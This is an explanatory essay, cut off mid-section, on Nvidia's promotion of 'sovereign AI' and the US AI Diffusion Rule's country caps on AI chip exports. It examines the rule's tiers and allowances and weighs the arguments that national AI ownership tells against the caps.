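# Nvidia's "sovereign AI" and the argument against national limits on AI chip exports

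## How the AI Diffusion Rule limited chip exports by country

"Sovereign AI" is the term that Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run most large AI models, uses for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and models. Starting in 2023, Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told governments that every country should own AI infrastructure as it owns other national infrastructure. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the AI computing power that most countries could import. Opponents of the rule used sovereign AI as one of their arguments against it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). People continued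 to argue about the caps after that, often citing a limit of 50,000 chips per country. That figure is correct but leaves out most of what the rule allowed.

### Chips, computing power and licences

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is the usual standard for comparison. An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic, but far too slowly to be useful for a large model.

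A model needs this arithmetic both in training and in use. In training, developers feed it huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training the largest models takes thousands of linked chips and several months. After that, answering each user's question takes more arithmetic, so a service with millions of users needs many chips just to run.

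Training an AI model with more computing power, or "compute", generally makes it better. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) titled its chapter on the subject "Compute: The Engine of AI Progress". Data and algorithms also matter, but they are harder to stop at a border than chips, which are physical objects that officials can count. Lennart Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, therefore describes compute as a "strategic leverage point" for shaping where AI spreads.

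The United States controls AI chip exports through export licences, which permit a particular seller to send particular goods to a particular buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on these licences. It may review applications under a presumption of approval, meaning it grants the licence unless it sees a problem, or under a presumption of denial. It also writes licence exceptions, which let sellers who meet set conditions ship without applying. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips whose production depends on American technology, and over their resale from one foreign country to another.

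BIS first used these powers against AI chips in October 2022, when it began to require licences for sending advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It wanted to keep China's military and intelligence services from using AI for weapons design, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the technical thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more countries and to companies with a parent in China, wherever they were buying. The extension addressed diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country that may not receive them. Before it, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in a country to which chips could be exported without a licence and buy there. In January 2026 BIS loosened the policy a little by introducing case-by-case review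 for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

That worry led BIS to expand its chip export controls from what CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls a simple line around China and a handful of other countries to a system covering the whole world.

### Three tiers of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the formal title of the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. BIS relaxed that requirement to different degrees for different groups of countries, which commentators called tiers.

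Tier 1 was the United States and 18 close allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies in Tier 1 could generally keep buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on, or rent them to customers from outside the group for training the most advanced models. This exception depended on headquarters as well as location, so a data centre in Germany with a Saudi parent company could not use it.

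Tier 3 covered the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counts 23 of them plus Macau. BIS kept the existing near-ban on chip exports to them.

Tier 2 consisted of every country that BIS had not placed in the other two tiers. It included Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and much of the European Union, since only ten of the EU's 27 members were in Tier 1. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120, but subtracting the other two tiers from the membership of the United Nations gives a figure closer to 150.

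### The country cap

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of chip computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does roughly 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). The formula includes bit length so that TPP stays the same when a chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, as the H100 does with 8-bit numbers.

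Each Tier 2 country could receive 790,000,000 TPP under ordinary licences over the three years from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) gives the same figure. The cap applied to total computing power rather than the number of chips, so a chip with twice the TPP of an H100 would use up twice as much of it. Every country in the tier had the same cap, so India and Malta each got the equivalent of 50,000 H100s.

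A seller would apply for a licence with a real purchase order attached, which made it harder to reserve part of a country's allowance speculatively. BIS would add the order's TPP to the country's running total. It would presume approval until the total reached the cap, then refuse further licences. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country came off the total. The cap covered only chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and some smaller chips with high performance for their area. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that Nvidia's H20 fell below this threshold.

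A government could double its country's allowance by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. The rule included a list of governments that had done so, which was empty when BIS published it.

### What a country could import beyond the cap

BIS counted only licensed chips towards the cap, and two large flows needed no individual licence.

The allowance for small orders was the simpler of the two. Any buyer with neither its own base nor its parent company's in Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, as long as it bought directly and not through a distributor. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply the allowance by ordering through its subsidiaries. For a university or a hospital chain, 1,700 H100s is a lot. Ten separate buyers in one country taking the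 maximum in all three years would bring in about 51,000, roughly doubling what the country could import under its cap alone.

The other flow, potentially far bigger, went to validated end users, companies that BIS had approved in advance to receive controlled chips under security conditions. BIS created two kinds. A *national* validated end user could be headquartered anywhere outside Tier 3 and needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Its allowance grew every quarter until 2027.

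| Allowance | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | up to 100,000 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| National validated end user, start of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
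| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The figures for national validated end users are running totals for one company in one country, and several such companies could operate in the same country. A single company could therefore end up with more than six times that country's cap.

*Universal* validated end users had to come from Tier 1 countries. In practice, these were mainly the big American cloud companies. One approval let them build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3, but they could place no more than 25% of their total computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could place 250,000 of them across Tier 2 but only 70,000 in any one country, such as Malaysia, so it would need at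 least four countries to use its full 25%.

For example, a Tier 2 country could receive about 491,000 H100s, nearly ten times its 50,000 cap. That total combines the cap itself, 51,000 for ten small buyers at their maximum, 320,000 for one national validated end user at the 2027 limit, and that American company's 70,000.

Countries might not have reached that total, because most of it depended on BIS approving particular companies. Applicants had to be free of ties to the militaries and intelligence services of Tier 3 countries and to have removed Chinese AI chips and advanced networking gear from their supply chains. They had to account for their chips twice a year, vet their staff, and meet physical standards that included a ban on windows in server rooms. A national applicant also had to explain how it could verify that the chips were still in the country, for instance by timing signals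 to nearby servers. BIS was unclear about what it wanted from the applicant's government. One passage of the rule makes an arrangement with Washington a condition of national status, but under another, officials "may" seek one first. A country with no approved companies could count only on its 50,000 chips and its small orders.

### The control on model weights

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, because anyone who steals the file containing a trained model's weights has the model without having to train it. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published its weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would presume denial for recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. Companies from Tier 1 could still store such weights in Tier 2 if the facility met the security standards.

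The rule exempted open models and any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody has a reason to steal a model when a better one is free. BIS also put no new limits on using advanced models over the internet, so a firm in Warsaw or Jakarta could still send questions to an American model.

If a country put all 50,000 H100s allowed under its cap into one cluster and ran them at 40% of their peak speed, a fairly ordinary rate, the cluster would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. BIS barred validated end users from training models above the threshold in Tier 2 countries without its permission. For everyone else, it relied on the largest training clusters outgrowing the country cap. BIS expected those clusters to grow about eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, so it raised the allowance for national validated end users at about that pace but kept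 the country cap fixed.

### Why the government wanted it

BIS feared that advanced models might let hostile states and terrorists design chemical and biological weapons, mount cyberattacks, and run more effective armies. It argued that exporting the chips to train such models raised the risk of diversion, even when the buyer was trustworthy and the country was an ally. It cited "credible open-source reporting" of Chinese companies buying through foreign subsidiaries. That reporting supports the claim that the route existed, but BIS gave no estimate of how many chips the companies had bought this way, so the rule's text is little help in judging whether worldwide caps were proportionate.

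Besides preventing diversion, BIS wanted to keep the most powerful computing in the United States and allied countries, so it capped sales even to honest buyers. It set the allowances for national validated end users about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought the most advanced models would need. BIS intended the delay to give governments time to learn what each new generation could do, and to prepare for it, before the means of building it spread. It accepted that limits could be too strict, because American developers might need large clusters abroad and much of the benefit of AI would be lost if foreign companies could not buy chips in large numbers.

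The rule offered greater access to chips in return for security commitments. A government that gave assurances doubled its cap, and a company that accepted the required guards, audits and vetting could buy chips outside the cap. BIS said the cap was meant to "encourage" companies to qualify, as well as to limit diversion. Without a limit on ordinary licences, few data-centre owners would have had much reason to remove their Chinese networking equipment and let American officials inspect their records.

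## What Nvidia means by "sovereign AI", and whether AI is national infrastructure

The country caps mattered most to governments that wanted their own AI chips. By the time BIS published the rule, Nvidia had been telling governments for more than a year that they should have their own.

### Where the phrase came from

Huang was using the phrase "sovereign AI" by November 2023. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Stanford University, quotes him telling a Paris conference that month that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". Nvidia also used the term on its earnings call that November. The Stack reported that the company expected "sovereign AI infrastructure" to become a multi-billion-dollar market within a few years, and gave examples from India, France, Britain and Germany.

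Huang was visiting governments at the time. Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on Nvidia's website, lists meetings over about six months with leaders in Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam. In February 2024 Huang told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needs to "own the production of their own intelligence". He argued that a country's data contains its culture, history and common sense, so the country should turn that data into AI itself. "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," he said, according to Zawya. The United Arab Emirates' AI minister, who was on stage with him, agreed and said the country was already building language models and acquiring computing power.

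Like Huang, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, called for national AI. According to CNAS (2024), he said that "every country ought to have some sovereign capability" in AI and encouraged India to set up national computing centres. His remark came before the Dubai speech, but not necessarily before the Paris one. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) cites a 2023 work by the computer scientist Zoubin Ghahramani, among others, for the related terms "compute sovereignty" and "sovereign AI compute".

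Nvidia made the phrase "sovereign AI" popular and attached it to a product, but the political idea behind it was already established. CNAS calls sovereign AI an offshoot of digital sovereignty, roughly the view that a state should control the data and networks inside its borders. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces one version of that view, "Internet sovereignty", to a 2010 Chinese government white paper.

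Nvidia later reworded its post on the Dubai talk. A copy from December 2025 has the heading "NVIDIA CEO: Every Country Needs Sovereign AI". By August 2026, Nvidia had shortened the heading to "NVIDIA CEO: Every Country Needs AI" and replaced "sovereign AI" in the text with "AI adapted for each country". Huang's quoted words did not change. Nvidia gave no reason for the edits, and it kept using the term. The news site Axios reported that Nvidia's Berlin conference in October 2026 included an offer of "sovereign" packages that combined its chips with a new family of open models (Basu 2026, *Nvidia's global power play*).

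Huang resigned as chief executive three weeks after the conference. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Kerravala (2026) quotes the board's chair, who attributed the resignation to personal behaviour that broke the company's standards. The interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia's plans would not change.

### Four meanings, tested on an Italian supercomputer

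Nvidia's definition of sovereign AI depends on the words "its own". Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, another company post, applies them to a nation's workforce and business networks as well as its infrastructure and data. The words are vague. A government might want chips on its territory, a data centre owned by the state or a domestic company, a model trained on its language and data, or a supply of equipment that no foreign government can cut off. It can get some of these without the others.

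One of Lee's examples, Fastweb, shows how much they differ. The Italian telecoms company announced that it would build a supercomputer from Nvidia's DGX systems, ready-made servers with eight linked chips each. It planned to use the machine to develop the first large language model trained natively in Italian, and then to offer AI services to Italian companies and public bodies.

If sovereign AI means chips on national territory, Fastweb's project qualifies. Keeping the chips in Italy has some practical value, since Italian regulators can inspect them and Italian data can stay in the country. Many countries have nothing comparable. Hawkins and colleagues looked for AI chips in the data centres of nine large public cloud companies, which together have about 70% of the world market. They found chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only one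 in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

Italy's sovereign supercomputer ultimately belonged to another state, since Fastweb's parent company was Swisscom and the Swiss government owns most of Swisscom. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, Fastweb could not have used the licence exception for Tier 1 companies, because its parent was in Tier 2.

When Hawkins and colleagues counted only data centres run by domestic companies, the list shrank to the United States, China and a few European countries. Their sample leaves out small local providers and state-owned supercomputers, the kind of project Nvidia calls sovereign, so it probably understates how common national ownership is.

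Fastweb does best on the model. Governments have reasons unrelated to Nvidia to want a model in their own language. Yew and colleagues describe how answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 presented the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea. Those answers contradicted the South Korean government's position and, they write, prompted Korean efforts to build national models. Singapore's government developed a model called SEA-LION, which its promoters say outperforms leading corporate models in Indonesian languages. But a country can train a local model on rented chips in someone else's data centre, so it can have a national model without buying hardware.

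Fastweb depends on foreign suppliers. Its chips and much of its software come from Nvidia, and the United States claims authority over their export. Almost every country is in the same position. The Oxford study found that only the United States and China host AI chips from domestic suppliers, and it put American companies' share of the chips at 95.5%, Sherwood News reported. The gaps in the sample matter less here, because the local projects the study misses mostly run on Nvidia chips too.

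The country caps limited the number of chips on a country's territory, but they were much less of an obstacle to building a modest national model. Lee describes a French machine with 1,016 H100s, owned by the cloud company Scaleway, as Europe's most powerful AI supercomputer of its type. A buyer in a capped country could have imported that many H100s in a year under the small-order allowance. A higher cap would not have freed a country from foreign control, since Washington could always lower it again.

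### The comparison with electricity, roads and telecoms

Nvidia bases its case for national ownership on a comparison between AI and older infrastructure. Lee notes that nations have long invested in domestic infrastructure, including transport and communications, and presents AI as the next thing to build. This means building "AI factories", Nvidia's term for data centres built to train and run AI models, "where data comes in and intelligence comes out". Huang predicted that they would become "the bedrock of modern economies". According to Yew and colleagues, Nvidia compares an AI factory, which turns data and energy into AI, to a power station, which turns water into electricity.

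Besides comparing AI to telecoms, Nvidia often sells through national phone companies, which already own data centres and have a relationship with the government. It promises to make them "sovereign infrastructure operators". Meinhardt and colleagues found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported AI factories by June 2026, with partners including Ooredoo in Qatar and Telconet in Ecuador.

AI resembles a power grid in its high fixed costs and its breadth of use. Lehdonvirta (2023), in *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, writes that a single graphics chip of the kind in a good home computer would need about 288 years to train ChatGPT. Finishing in a month would therefore take around 3,500 of them, plus a building and a power supply. Once the model exists, hospitals, banks and ministries can all use it. That breadth of use gives governments an ordinary economic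 reason to invest, because a private company would not capture all the benefits.

Even if AI is national infrastructure, it does not follow that every country should build its own. High fixed costs are usually a reason to share something among as many users as possible, and AI's users could live in several countries. *Sovereign AI* (2025) also compares AI with electricity and the internet, but concludes that sovereignty is a matter of degree and depends on how a country spends its resources and deals with other countries.

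The infrastructure analogy is weaker on how long the equipment lasts. A road or a dam can serve for decades, but Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year. Kerravala gives the current schedule as Vera Rubin in 2026, Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. A country that bought H100s in 2023 still has working chips, which may be adequate for running a hospital's translation service but are a poor basis for competing with the newest American models. A government that wants to keep up has to keep buying new chips. The building, the power connection and the trained staff hold their value for longer.

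A country can also rent computing from abroad, which it cannot do with a road. A company in Nairobi can use chips in Ireland with a delay of under a second. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* lists cost, delays and political conditions as the drawbacks of renting from American or Chinese firms. Its example of a political condition is an Emirati firm's agreement to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia chips, which suggests that buyers of hardware face such conditions too.

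Legal exposure is a better argument against renting. The CLOUD Act, an American law, lets the authorities demand data from an American cloud company even when the data is abroad. Some governments have looked for arrangements between renting and owning. In France, Meinhardt and colleagues explain, S3NS runs a cloud service on Google's technology, but the French defence group Thales owns most of the company, so that foreign authorities have less legal power over the data.

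The last difficulty is that one foreign company supplies most of the equipment. The comparison with telecoms helps Nvidia's case a little, since most countries import their telephone exchanges and their phone networks still count as national infrastructure. But phone companies can choose among several large suppliers from different countries, while a government's alternatives to Nvidia are mostly other American companies, such as AMD and Intel.

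### Whether sovereign AI only moves the dependence

Critics argue that a country which leaves an American cloud company for an Nvidia data centre still depends on an American company. Meinhardt and colleagues call it a paradox that Nvidia and its rivals promise countries ownership while making them more reliant on American technology. Developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips and software, and would have to rewrite a lot of code to switch to another maker's. Basu similarly concludes that the countries Huang was courting in 2026 "may find themselves more reliant than ever on one American company".

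Academics call what Nvidia and the cloud companies sell "sovereignty as a service". Yew and colleagues compare it to the Middle East's 20th-century oil concessions, which gave American and British companies exclusive rights over land nominally under a local government's control. They worry that a company that sells sovereignty also gets to define it. Tech Policy Press applies the same criticism to Nvidia's projects in countries from Denmark to Thailand. Yew and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison, which is that oil companies came to take a resource already in the ground, whereas Nvidia brings one in. They reply that AI companies may still extract something of value, such as data, and recommend that governments trace where their data goes and measure how much technology they actually acquire.

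American export controls on Nvidia chips significantly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. A country in that position depends on both a foreign company to make the chips and a foreign government to license their export. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes work arguing that full AI sovereignty is out of reach for most nations and that foreign suppliers can restrict or revoke access when politics changes.

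The kind of dependence a country has still matters. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account overnight. A chip maker can refuse to sell the next generation, withhold software updates or stop supplying parts, but chips already installed will keep working for some time. Britain saw the risk of relying on a company's data centres when OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK project, on which the British government had rested some of its hopes for sovereign AI. A country with its own machines would have had more time to adjust.

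Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026) replies to the critics on this point. It accepts that only the United States and China can afford to control every layer of AI, and proposes that other countries pool a small amount of computing power. This is meant to make their dependence reversible, since a government with some computing power to fall back on can hold out in a dispute with a supplier. If the shared computing power runs on Nvidia chips, it protects a country much better against a cloud company than against Nvidia or the US government.

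Meinhardt and colleagues are critical, but they also think Nvidia and the others are meeting real needs. Many of the projects keep government records inside the country, and some have given local developers their first access to advanced chips after years of waiting behind other buyers. These gains are worthwhile, though calling them "sovereignty" overstates them.

### Nvidia's interest in the idea

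Nvidia makes money when a government decides that it needs its own data centre, and the company openly sought such customers. Huang said in early 2024 that most of the computing market had been in the United States, but that AI would affect "literally every single country" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). A few American technology giants were driving Nvidia's growth at the time, and he was trying to sell to more companies and government agencies.

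Nvidia's revenue from sovereign AI is hard to establish because the headline results it published on 17 November 2026 do not list it separately. Total revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October was $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the company divides the data-centre figure into $60.1 billion from "hyperscale" customers, meaning the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. National projects probably fall mostly into the $47.5 billion, but so do many purely commercial ones.

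Meinhardt and colleagues write that sovereign AI reportedly brought Nvidia roughly $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. That percentage implies total revenue of about $214 billion, so the $30 billion must cover about a full year. The figure also depends on what counts as sovereign. A stricter definition would exclude Fastweb, a commercial company with a foreign parent.

Nvidia had particular reasons to want these customers in 2026. The big cloud companies were designing chips to replace Nvidia's, and some of the smaller ones, which had borrowed heavily to buy Nvidia's chips, looked financially weak. In October Huang spent a week travelling around Europe before the Berlin conference. He announced investments in four startups in France and five more in Britain, presented a new supercomputer in Sweden, and urged Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, to ease regulation. Basu puts Nvidia's European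 investments at roughly $10 billion and reports that investors were uneasy about Nvidia financing its own customers, because the practice makes real demand hard to judge.

None of this shows that Huang was wrong. Governments had their own reasons to worry about foreign AI, as the Korean case shows. The European Commission was calling for public and private investment in AI infrastructure to reduce Europe's dependence on outside providers. Nvidia's commercial interest gives more reason to doubt claims that a buyer cannot easily check, especially about how much computing a country needs and what it will cost.

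### Whether small countries would waste their money

In Dubai, the UAE's minister asked Huang what he would do as the leader of a developing country. Huang said he would begin by turning its language and culture into a large language model. "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard," he said. Eleven months earlier, Lehdonvirta had written that the computing power for large AI models could be out of reach for even medium-sized states.

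Lehdonvirta, unlike Huang, was talking about the most advanced models. A government that adapts an existing open model to its own language needs far fewer chips. Huang's claim is reasonable for that smaller project, but a government that used it to justify building a large data centre would be making an expensive mistake.

Hawkins and colleagues point out that attracting data centres makes a country's access to computing more secure but also uses up energy, water and land, which affects people who live nearby. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), which deals with poorer countries, concentrates on computing because it has the heaviest physical footprint of any part of sovereign AI. It defines sovereign AI as the ability to *govern* important AI systems under national law with enough operational autonomy, whereas Nvidia defines it in terms of producing them. By the paper's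 definition, a small country might do better to spend its money on regulators and engineers who understand the systems it rents.

Countries can keep costs down by sharing. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that Nvidia mentioned to investors in 2023, belongs to EuroHPC, a partnership of European states, so no member had to pay for it alone. It was planned to have nearly 24,000 Nvidia chips, about half the number of H100s in a country cap. Singapore and Rwanda have similarly encouraged small states to combine their demand and expertise, in a guide they wrote for a group of 108 countries.

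Iceland chose an even cheaper option, giving OpenAI high-quality Icelandic data in return for access to its models as part of an effort to preserve the language. Huang had told governments in Dubai never to let other people do this work. Iceland got a model that handles Icelandic better without building a data centre, but OpenAI owns the model.

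## The argument against country caps, premise by premise

When BIS announced the country caps in January 2025, Nvidia did not use the idea of sovereign AI in its first public argument against them.

### Who connected national AI to the caps

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, made that first argument in a seven-paragraph statement. He objected to government control of computing that he called "mainstream", a word he used five times, and warned that the rule would "squander America's hard-won technological advantage". He did not use the phrase "sovereign AI" or claim that countries should own AI infrastructure. He came closest to discussing national ambitions when he said that AI was "unlocking the potential of nations".

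Finkle's argument fits poorly with what Huang was telling governments. Finkle compared the controlled technology to gaming PCs, and in another statement, quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions*, he objected to controls on "everyday" data-centre computers. Huang, meanwhile, was presenting data centres full of Nvidia chips as the bedrock of national economies. Finkle was addressing Washington, where Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had already lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule, according to Fortune (2025).

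Capped governments connected the rule to their own AI plans within days. Notes from Poland (2025) reported that Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, had just told parliament that the country would lead Europe in building AI factories. After the announcement, he complained that Washington "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, asked whether the Americans wanted "to slow down development in Switzerland", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. Swissinfo also reported that Switzerland later hired a large Washington lobbying firm.

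The European Commission objected too. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Science Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) adds the more specific fear that the controls could derail plans to train models on European supercomputers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a widespread view in India that the rule would make it harder for American technology companies to build AI infrastructure and develop models there.

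In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took up the capped countries' complaint. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, he asked the new administration to remove the numerical caps but keep the security standards for data centres. He had just announced in Warsaw a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centres in Poland. He wanted Poles to have more AI computing, but much of it would have belonged to Microsoft, so his proposal fell short of sovereign AI in Nvidia's sense.

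Huang discussed sovereign AI and the export rule together in May 2025, when the Trump administration was already abandoning the rule. At Computex, a trade fair in Taiwan, he told journalists that "every region realizes they need to build their own AI infrastructure". In the same answer he praised the end of the rule as "a great reversal of a wrong policy", according to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). About a week later, in Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), he told investors that the rule had ended just as countries were beginning to see AI as infrastructure. Nvidia had done a lot to spread the idea of national AI, but the capped governments were the main ones to use it as an objection to the caps.

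None of these people set out a complete argument. Put together, their statements give one with four premises:

1. Every country has a legitimate claim to its own AI computing.
2. The caps would have denied countries that computing.
3. Countries that could not get American chips would have bought Chinese ones.
4. Selling American chips widely serves American security better than rationing them.

The first two premises concern fairness to countries like Poland and India. An American official could accept both and still keep the caps because security mattered more. The other two concern American interests, and they would count against the caps even if the United States owed other countries nothing.

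### Whether every country has a claim to its own AI computing

Huang supports the claim by arguing that AI is infrastructure, like electricity, and that "every country will have it". That prediction does not establish that anyone has a right to buy chips.

The European governments had a better case, based on equal treatment. Poland is a NATO ally, yet BIS put it in the same tier as countries with no American alliance, while companies across the border in Germany could buy freely. Gawkowski's ministry said nobody had consulted it. Parmelin said he found the sorting of countries hard to understand and did not know whether it was based on security.

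Still, a country's right to build something does not oblige other countries to sell it the parts. Governments routinely restrict exports with military uses, and a country refused such a sale can rarely claim that the refusal violates its rights.

This objection is weaker because the United States also restricted chips made abroad. BIS claimed authority over Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips, so a Polish university buying them directly from a supplier in Taiwan would have come under the same controls. The university could not easily have bought similar chips elsewhere, since no other country came close to producing the latest generation, as Swissinfo noted. A government that controls nearly the whole supply of something has more to justify when it blocks sales.

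In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, "strongly supports" the rule but accepts part of the complaint. It suggests that countries with good data-centre security and technology controls should be able to move to a better tier, which would answer much of the Polish objection. Poland had a reasonable claim to clear conditions and a fair hearing, but not to as many chips as it could afford.

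### Whether the caps would have denied it

India's public AI programme is a useful test because the government had set a target. Mathew (2025), in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India*, reports that the IndiaAI Mission initially wanted 10,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that includes the H100), and that the cap would therefore not affect it. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* gives the goal as 10,000 to 18,000. If they were all H100s, they would have used this much of India's basic cap:

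10,000 ÷ 50,000 = 20%

18,000 ÷ 50,000 = 36%

The programme fits comfortably, but the result depends on the chip, because BIS counted computing power. Anthropic lists Nvidia's newer GB200 at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 40,000. If India had bought 18,000 of those, it would have used 91% of the cap:

18,000 × 40,000 = 720,000,000 TPP, out of 790,000,000

Private buyers drew on the same cap, and some had much bigger plans. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, planned a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia in Jamnagar, according to Outlook Business. Anthropic gives the GB200's power use as 1,200 watts. If half of the gigawatt reached the chips and the rest went to cooling and other equipment, the site could run more than 400,000 of them. Their combined computing power would be about 21 times India's basic cap, and more than three times what BIS would have let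 a national validated end user install in one country by 2027. Reliance could have started building under the rule but could not have filled the site by then without a change of policy. In April 2025 an executive at an American chip company expected Indian demand to pass 50,000 GPUs soon, the Carnegie Endowment reported.

Poland had more room under its cap. Its deputy digital affairs minister, Dariusz Standerski, said the country was using less than 10% of the new limit and that the cap would not halt its AI development in 2025 or 2026. But he considered the cap a long-term problem and told Polskie Radio that the decision was "incomprehensible".

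Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has 10,752 chips of the H100's generation, equivalent to about a fifth of the cap. These chips would not have counted towards the cap, because Alps was already running before 2025. Its operators had enough chips for the time being but worried about an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, after the period for which BIS had set the cap. The cap might have affected Swiss companies sooner. CH++, a Swiss non-profit that promotes science and technology, estimated that the country's 20 largest companies could easily use about 60% of it.

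The caps were more harmful than current use suggests. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, was planning for the next five years and told Swissinfo that this was impossible "if you don't even know if your orders will be realised". Smith similarly wrote that customers in capped countries had lost confidence that they could buy enough computing in future. Approval as a national validated end user would have helped, but no company could count on it. The 2027 allowance that came with approval was enough for a cluster three times the size of xAI's Colossus, which the Takshashila Institution called the world's largest public AI cluster in early 2025.

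The caps would have allowed a country enough chips to build a language model on its national culture, as Huang recommended to developing countries when he spoke in Dubai. They would have seriously hindered a country that wanted to sell computing to the world or train the most advanced models. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, concluded that Tier 2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". He read the rule correctly, since BIS wanted the largest training clusters to stay in the United States and allied countries.

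### Whether capped countries would have bought Chinese chips

Smith called the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" and compared the danger to China's rise in 5G phone networks. According to Semafor's *Microsoft calls US chip curbs a 'strategic misstep' in global AI race* (2025), he wrote that Beijing was already telling countries they could not rely on the United States. Oracle predicted that the rule would hand most of the world market to Chinese competitors. Industry experts quoted in Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) also thought capped countries might turn to Chinese suppliers.

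Huang told journalists at Computex that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and that Chinese technology had taken the rest. This is decent evidence that export controls help Chinese chip makers in China, where the government supports them and buyers could not get Nvidia's best products at all. It is much weaker evidence about Poland, which could still have bought 50,000 H100s.

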